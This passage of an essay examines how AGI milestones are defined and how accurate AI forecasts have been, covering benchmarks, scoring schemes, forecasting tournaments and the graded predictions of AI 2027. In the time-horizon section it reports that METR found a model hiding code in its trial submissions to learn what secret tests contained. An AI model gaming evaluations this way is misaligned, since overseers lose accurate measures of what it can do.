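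Exams have failed as milestones in the same way. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, GPT-3 scored about 43% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts get, according to Sarma and colleagues. Dan Hendrycks, who led the team that wrote MMLU, later led another that tried to measure general intelligence directly. GPT-4 scored only 27% on that measure, with no points for solving unfamiliar problems on the spot (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025, *A Definition of AGI*).

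These tests work better on people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can pass a law exam can almost always remember on Tuesday what a client said on Monday. A developer can train a model that passes the exam but can't remember the conversation, so the exam may be a misleading test of a model even if it is informative about a law graduate. IBM had the same problem in 2011, when its Watson system won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. According to *AGI Progress Report*, the company spoke of applying Watson to "all sorts of applications in the world", but a human champion's general knowledge comes with many abilities that Watson didn't have.

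Another weakness of short Turing tests is that their results depend on the judges. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum discovered this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned users' own statements into questions.

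Even a well-designed test may not show clearly whether a model has reached a milestone. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, and 62.7% without it. If the milestone had been 90%, Astra would have passed only with the adapter.

### When one odd requirement decides the date

A milestone that requires passing several different tests is harder to reach without general ability. But a system has to pass every test, so a single unusual one can determine when the milestone is reached.

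Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts a 1970 prediction, which *Life* attributed to Marvin Minsky, that included a list of milestones. Machines would soon read Shakespeare, tell jokes, play office politics, grease a car and have a fight. A chatbot can do the first two, but greasing a car requires a capable robot. Anyone using the list to judge progress would therefore have to wait for advances in robotics, no matter how much chatbots improved.

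One of the four tests in the Metaculus question on weakly general AI is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. When GPT-4 was current, Andy Matuschak wrote in his online notes that he was "pretty confident" a specially trained version could pass the other three. He was less sure about the game because the model responded too slowly to play in real time. By Ethan Mollick's count, the game was still the only test left to pass in February 2026. In between, the best models' time horizons had grown from minutes to hours, but the number of tests passed didn't reflect that growth.

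A longer list of tests is harder to pass without general ability, but it is also more likely to contain an odd test that delays the whole milestone. One compromise is to require most of the tests instead of all of them. Suppose there are 20 tests, and a forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of passing each by 2030. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all 20 is 12%, but the chance of passing at least 18 is 68%. Real results wouldn't be independent, which would bring the two figures closer together, but the choice of pass mark would still have a large effect on the forecast.

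### When solved problems stop counting

People often stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Researchers call this the "AI effect". Hendrycks and colleagues describe AGI as "a constantly moving goalpost" for this reason.

The term AGI came from an attempt to return to the field's original goal. By about 2000, people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). In 2001, some researchers planning a book wanted a name for the original goal, a machine with the full range of human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The group learned some years later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article about military technology.

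People sometimes change a criterion after a machine meets it because they have learned something. Many people once expected that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would need something like general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997 but couldn't do much else, so they were right to stop using chess as a test. But people can also change a criterion to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, and an outside observer can't easily tell which they are doing.

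It helps to ask what the system still lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, object that models can't store new long-term memories, an ability the earlier exams didn't measure, and they describe how to test it. Someone who says only that a model "doesn't really understand" hasn't named anything a future model could succeed or fail at.

Another way to check the new criterion is to ask whether people meet it. In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) complain about sceptics who are "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". They argue that individual people fail at many things without anyone doubting their general intelligence. If a critic requires AI to make discoveries worthy of Einstein, for example, most people would fail that test too.

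The best protection against a shifting criterion is to write it down before anyone knows the result. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, did this in 2022 when he listed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra produces proofs that a computer can check, which is close to the last task. Anyone can hold Marcus to his list, although cooking requires a robot, so this list too may stay unfinished until its most unusual task is done.

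### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think it is a mistake to search for the right criterion for AGI. Their May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, *AGI is not a milestone*, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because an explosion is unmistakable and the bomb changed the world at once, but they expect AGI to have neither property.

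They divide the definitions into three kinds and reject each.

- Some definitions concern AI's effects on the world, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But these effects depend on what people allow. An AI can't fully replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run experiments on patients, however capable it is.
- Others concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands cause and effect. Nobody has a reliable way to observe this.
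- Most concern performance on tests, and developers can improve test results without making a system more useful.

Their discussion of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, shows how hard the third kind can be to settle. They write that a better version of o3 would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program and run it. Whether that counts as the model's own ability is again a matter of choice.

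Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could only meaningfully identify AGI in retrospect. Forecasters on one Metaculus question seem to expect historians to date its arrival precisely. Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known* asks how many hours earlier historians will decide that the system came online. The median from 60 forecasters was about 1,210 hours, or seven weeks, and the middle half of the probability ran from nine days to seven months. If capability grows gradually, historians will have to choose a threshold too, though they will know more about what came after it.

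The essay's case that AGI has no observable threshold is convincing. Its further claim, that declaring AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety, needs more support. That claim depends on predictions that AI will spread through the economy over decades and that people will choose to keep it under supervision, and either could turn out wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for an exception: AI that greatly accelerates its own development might have sudden effects, and they want early warning of it. They say definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, since AGI could arrive without it, and it could arrive without AGI. A year and a half later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes the exception more important. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AI to transform the world within a few years, now concentrates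 on the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. They and Narayanan and Kapoor, two prominent sceptics of that view, therefore agree that forecasting when other events will happen may be more useful than forecasting when AGI will arrive.

### Has general AI already arrived?

Chen and colleagues start from the same lack of a marked threshold but conclude that, by "reasonable standards", existing systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the passage. They assume that people have general intelligence. Since children, average adults and Einstein all have it, with different strengths and to different degrees, they argue that it can't require excellence at everything. They argue that it doesn't require independence either, because a system that acts only when someone gives it a task could still be intelligent.

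In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies that good performance on individual tasks, many of them well known, isn't the same as general intelligence. He also accuses Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI has historically meant, and such changes can make a milestone easier to reach as well as harder.

Matuschak's description of GPT-4 as "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" is more informative than a yes or no answer to whether it was AGI. He thought it could do almost any short intellectual task at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. Someone who denied that GPT-4 was AGI could accept all of that and give more weight to the amnesia.

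If no clear line marks the arrival of AGI, we should expect disputes about it before, during and after the period in which most people change their minds, so a dispute is very weak evidence of where AI is in that process. This weakens Huxiu's argument that the dispute over GPT-6 Astra is evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, which assumes that the arguments would stop if a system had really crossed the line.

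The main danger for a reader of forecasts is confusing the two uses of "AGI". If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI has already arrived, a company head who predicts it in three years must mean something else by the term, so both can be right about what the machines can do.

### Levels and scores

A graded scheme replaces the single threshold with several. Morris, Legg and colleagues took the idea from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate a system by how well it performs on most non-physical tasks, compared with adults who have the relevant skill.

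| Level | Performance on most tasks | Definitions that Morris and colleagues place here |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's "cognitive tasks that people can typically do", and several others |
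| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | – |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | – |

The table makes some arguments unnecessary, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can be right that AI reached one level in 2023 even though OpenAI is still three levels below the one its charter describes. A forecaster can also date each level separately, and the gaps between the dates show how much the forecast depends on the definition.

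Dividing general intelligence into levels, as Morris and colleagues do, turns one vague threshold into several. They don't provide a benchmark, because nobody could list every task that a general intelligence might do. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. One failure at something people can typically do is enough to show that a system hasn't reached a level, but they decline to say how many passes would show that it has. They expect the required share of passes to be very high but below 100%, since people are inconsistent too.

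As a result, classifying a system still takes judgement. The 2025 revision of the paper says no public system had reached the Competent level. Todd goes through the abilities one at a time in *Do we already have AGI?* and finds that current systems are already superhuman at reading text and recalling information. A system's level describes its performance on most tasks, so it can be superhuman at some and still be at the bottom level overall. Google DeepMind has since published a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of the human mental abilities that a general AI should match.

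Hendrycks and colleagues go further and give each system a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult. Their tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Ten broad abilities count for ten points each.

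| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that most of the gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and that neither model could learn something and remember it later. The total also depends heavily on weighting all ten abilities equally. GPT-5 gets 36 out of 40 points (90%) on the first four abilities and 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six.

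As with other lists of requirements, forecasting when a model will score 100% means guessing when developers will solve one problem, in this case storing long-term memories. The score for that ability stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which gives no trend to extend, and the total can't pass 90% until it rises. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line through the totals reaches 100% in early 2029, but extending the line that far assumes developers will have solved the memory problem by then.

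*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, rates this kind of definition highly for its tested theory and its precise comparison with educated adults. But it also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system only has to do well when prompted or must also act on its own. Psychologists developed the theory without AI in mind, but someone still had to decide how to adapt the tests for machines and how to weight them.

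Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict which jobs AI could do. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a system could reach 100% and still be a poor accountant. A company might also automate its accounts with a system that scores far lower.

### Events that are easier to date

Some milestones are clear-cut even though the abilities behind them grow gradually. A proof of a theorem, for example, is either correct or not, and it has a date. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. When an OpenAI model solved one in autumn 2026, there was no debate about what "solving" meant.

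A forecaster who chooses the proof of a theorem as the milestone avoids arguing over the definition. But the proof covers only one kind of work, so the forecaster still has to explain what it would imply about anything else AI might do. Its date may also be hard to predict, because it depends on which problem happens to suit the models and who decides to try it.

Other milestones depend on what people would do with AI. The automated coder, for example, depends on whether a company would rather give up AI or its human programmers. A list of tests has to name the qualities that matter in advance, but a manager making this choice would weigh speed, reliability, judgement and everything else that matters to the work without anyone having to list them. The required coding uplift is also easier to estimate than the required time horizon, which is one reason the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives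 uplift the most weight.

No company is likely to face exactly this choice, because it can keep both its AI and its programmers. Outsiders would have to rely on what managers say they would do, and managers who sell AI have a commercial interest in the answer. Hiring and spending are easier to observe, but a company might stop hiring programmers because of a recession rather than because of AI.

A business experiment tests an AI on a real task rather than a hypothetical one. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million within several months. Huxiu describes a cruder trial, in which an AI ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Profit is a clear result, but it depends partly on luck. Morris and colleagues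 add that an AI whose only goal is to make money might do so in harmful ways.

### Watching several indicators

The choice of definition affects policy as well as forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues propose tracking several indicators: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic benefits, investment in computing, and abilities that matter for national security.

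This fits uneven progress better than a single date does. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%. Some decisions don't depend on AGI at all. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so uneven. He warns in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) that AI may already have dangerous capabilities, which researchers need to test for directly.

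Sarma and colleagues recommend basing different policy decisions on different evidence. Governments should base security measures on what AI can do, even before its developer releases it. They can wait for measurable changes in employment before adjusting some labour policies, if they have already prepared unemployment insurance and training programmes. They should continue to support research regardless of the forecasts.

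When there are many indicators, people can focus on whichever ones support their existing view. Deciding in advance which results should prompt a rethink makes this harder. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone with long timelines should reconsider them if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

They don't go as far as recommending "trip wires" that would set off a particular policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and none of these events changed policy dramatically on its own. People had trouble choosing thresholds in advance and then disagreed about what crossing them meant. An automatic rule can also encourage evasion. If a law applied above a certain amount of training compute, for example, a developer could use slightly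 less.

A trigger that only requires officials to hold a review is easier to defend than one that automatically imposes a ban or subsidy. If the trigger goes off too early, a review wastes some time in meetings, whereas a ban or subsidy could do lasting damage. But officials can hold the review and then do nothing.

Even this modest kind of trigger needs careful wording. Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development doesn't necessarily mean that AI is more than halfway to the 50% trigger, because leading a piece of work may not be the same as substantially automating it, and one company's research isn't all AI research. Anyone who intends to act on the 50% figure should decide now which work to count, how to count it and who will count it.

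## How accurate have short-range AI forecasts been?

A forecast is easiest to grade if it names a test, a score and a date, because nobody has to decide whether AI has become "general". Researchers have collected such forecasts since 2019 and compared them with what happened. Professional forecasters mostly expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Heads of AI companies tended to make vaguer predictions, and the best-known ones gave dates that were too early.

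### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

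| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam-style questions in many subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

In 2021, the best AI system scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. Forecasters expected the score to roughly double by 2022, but it rose about sevenfold. They had also predicted a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, and AI reached about that score three years early.

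The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. One day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The answer to a question about a single date can depend on when one paper comes out, so the size of this miss is weaker evidence of the forecasters' skill than it seems.

Hypermind also limited how much uncertainty people could express, which made some forecasts too narrow. But Steinhardt had commissioned a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which faced no such limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026.

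Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly underestimated progress on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

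It probably helped that everyone had just seen a huge jump. Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed most of the actual sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models would train on more data.

How accurate a forecast looked also depended on the question's rules. The MATH question excluded systems that used a calculator. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3%. If the rules had allowed that system, a forecast of about 70% would have looked much too low.

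### The 2022 tournament

The larger and more elaborate Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast events ranging from nuclear war to AI test scores, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). They worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

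By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The experts are people who work on AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
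| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Better language models pushed up all four results, so the results aren't independent. If they were, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', but the actual evidence in the experts' favor is much weaker than that.

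The tournament does not show that specialists should generally be trusted over generalists, because specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved. Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters about their own technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

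Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula. This is encouraging for forecasters who start from trends, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly. A trend line drawn through MATH scores in early 2022 would have missed the jump to 50%.

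The tournament's forecasts of general AI have yet to be tested. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median superforecaster said 1% and the median AI expert 9%, but only five AI experts answered.

So far, accuracy on the resolved questions has not shown whose forecasts to believe on the unresolved ones. The institute found almost no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

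### The biggest misses were in mathematics

In the 2016 survey that Asterisk graded, the median AI researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. Another group of researchers answered the same question in 2022 and put the date at 2037. AI was solving important open problems by autumn 2026, about 40 years ahead of the first forecast and 11 ahead of the second. The 2016 group also expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020, but it still hadn't when Asterisk published its article.

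Later forecasts were also too slow. Todd of 80,000 Hours, who expected fast progress, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had saturated it by September. He probably meant the hardest tier, because the best score on the main set of problems had already passed 40% by the end of 2025.

In 2025, the median expert on LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

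Since the experts thought this more likely than not, the result doesn't contradict them. But it came much earlier than their answer implied. If the chance is the same every year, 6% a year adds up to 60% over 15 years:

1 − 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 60%.

On that assumption, the typical expert gave it less than a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Some experts may have put most of the probability in the early years, but we can't tell from a single figure for 2040.

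### Two forecasts of time horizons in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how long the best model's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Nearly all the growth the experts expected in eight months appeared in under three weeks, although some of the jump reflects the time METR takes to test a model.

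Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week from METR's November update, presumably for 50% success. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds roughly to a little over seven hours at 80%, which is already double the experts' forecast for the end of the year. That is also close to the eight hours that the median expert on the same panel expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

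Other estimates are higher still. Naam quotes 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September, but this figure was estimated from other benchmark scores, not measured.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows that forecasters can also overcorrect. On 14 January she predicted that the best model's 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, she judged this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

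The November figure of about 40 hours matches her original 80th percentile. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 52 hours by the end of the year, which is higher than she first expected but half of her revised guess. However, METR has added more open-ended tasks since March, and models might do better on the kind of task she had in mind.

Forecasts like these are becoming harder to grade because the models cheat on the tests. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so the same choice could determine whether a forecast was right.

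### What company heads predicted

In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". He named no test, but it is hard to find one that would prove him right. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet in November 2026 Hong found no model that could do any of Epoch AI's own tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Musk doesn't seem to think the prediction came true, since in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or by the end of 2027 at the latest.

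There is more disagreement about whether Dario Amodei's best-known forecast came true. In March 2025 Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that AI would be writing "90% of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all software, the forecast was clearly wrong by September. In April, Satya Nadella had put the share at Microsoft at only 20–30%. But in October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% figure had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with.

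Whether even that narrower claim is true depends on how one counts. AI can write 90% of the lines while people decide what to build, reject bad attempts and check the rest. Amodei himself said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. Taking "90% of the code" to mean 90% of a programmer's job makes the forecast much stronger than the one he made.

Sam Altman hedged more in January 2025, when he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Programmers did start handing work to agents in 2025, and by September Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. OpenAI's more general ChatGPT agent, which could book a trip, struggled to attract users.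 Readers can cite Claude Code as evidence that Altman was right or ChatGPT agent as evidence that he was wrong, but neither result would strictly refute him because he wrote "may".

These three statements are a poor sample of what company heads have said, because people remember them for missing or nearly missing. In Todd's broader comparison of predictions with 18 months of progress, company heads were only slightly too optimistic.

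### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best case for checking forecasts in detail, because it made many numerical predictions and its authors later graded them. It describes AI automating all coding early in 2027 and developing into superintelligence by the end of that year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated a "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. It reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took six months instead of two, which is a pace of about a third.

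| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | – | Behind pace |
| Computing power | – | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

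In February 2026 they concluded that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July they added a note raising this estimate to roughly 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%.

In the scenario, the start of 2027 comes 21 months after April 2025, and the end of 2027 comes 33 months after. Dividing each figure by the pace of real progress relative to the scenario gives how many months after April 2025 real progress would reach the same points.

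| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Raising the pace from 65% to 90% brings the calculated date for superintelligence forward by 14 months. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be later than calculated, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Adjusted for that slowdown, the 65% pace put full coding automation in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030.

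The assumption that progress will stay at 70% of the scenario's pace is also a strong one. The scenario speeds up sharply in 2027, when AI takes over AI research, so real progress would have to speed up sharply too.

### How far to trust the authors' grades

To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their data and reported that progress was slower than they had forecast, when they could have stressed their revenue forecast. But forecasters who grade themselves have many choices to make, and several of these choices made a large difference to the grade.

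The first was how to average the predictions. They grouped predictions by topic and averaged across topics, which gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They argue that grouping is the better method.

Because of an error, the graph published with the scenario showed METR's 80% time horizon growing faster than the forecasters' own model predicted. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as the corrected curve predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published one did. Most readers had seen only the published graph, so it seems fairer to judge the forecast by the lower figure and the model by the higher one.

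Some of the quantities are guesses. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power the largest training runs used. The estimate of how much AI sped up research fell behind pace mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimate for early 2025, which changed the starting point of the comparison as well as the end point.

Outsiders had noticed the main misses much earlier. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the graph showed a horizon of four hours at the end of the year, while GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. The best published figure was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. Another reader noted that the SWE-bench score was about ten points below the level forecast for the end of that month.

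Naam judges the original scenario more harshly than its authors do. He calculates that its time horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply at 80% success, and 114 times as long as Google's imply. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 111 would put reality more than two years behind the scenario. However, OpenAI and Google measured messy research inside their own companies, while the scenario's graph was about tidy programming tasks. His comparison is a fair criticism of reading the graph as a forecast of real work, but it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong about the tasks it covered.

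The descriptive predictions are even more open to interpretation. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge most of them to be on pace. They were right that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants and that few people would use them. They concede that coding agents did not commonly take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack and Teams, but argue that the prediction was right in spirit because people were giving agents more independence. A critic could reasonably count that prediction as a miss.

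Even if all the scenario's predictions for 2025 were correct, they would be limited evidence for the rest of it, because someone who expected AI to keep improving at an ordinary rate could have made many of the same ones. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI will speed up its own development so much that superintelligence follows within months of automated coding, and events in 2025 barely tested that claim.

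### Do test results come early and practical effects late?

Many people who follow AI have concluded that models pass tests sooner than expected but change the world more slowly. Older forecasts give this some support. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in the forecasts. When Prieto separated the questions by type, however, he found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, but that could easily have been chance.

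Prieto himself doubts that this is much evidence about practical effects. The questions about computing power mostly concerned supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, and the number of new papers in any six months depends on when conferences fall. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had much effect.

The results of a survey for 2025 were different. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people around the start of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares them with what happened.

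| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
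| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with one clear underestimate and one modest overestimate. The largest error was in forecasting revenue, which respondents underestimated, contrary to the supposed pattern. This was partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true figure would have given only $19 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

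These forecasters were unusual because half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. That belief could have led them to overestimate everything, and they did overestimate public concern about technology. But those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who gave later dates, so a person can predict next year's scores well and still expect AGI too early or too late.

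Investment has also surprised people. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes ten predictions each autumn and grades them a year later. In October 2024 it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline, but it rose. The report also predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept an AI-generated paper, and one did within six months.

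So the pattern doesn't hold for practical effects in general. Customers have paid for AI sooner than even its enthusiasts predicted, but AI has been slower to take over whole jobs than Musk and Altman forecast. Both can be true if companies buy AI to help their staff with parts of the work. By 2025, forecasters who knew the field had largely stopped underestimating benchmark results, at least when forecasting one year ahead and in areas other than hacking. The errors in mathematics and time horizons in 2026 suggest that this improvement was partly luck, or that progress then sped up again.

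It is also hard to tell whether the errors depend on the kind of question or on who made the forecast. Superforecasters and academics made most of the forecasts about test scores, while company heads made most of the famous ones about work. If the first group is cautious and the second is keen to sell, AI would seem to reach test scores earlier than forecast and change work later than forecast, even if both were equally predictable.

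### Why resolved forecasts make AI look faster than expected

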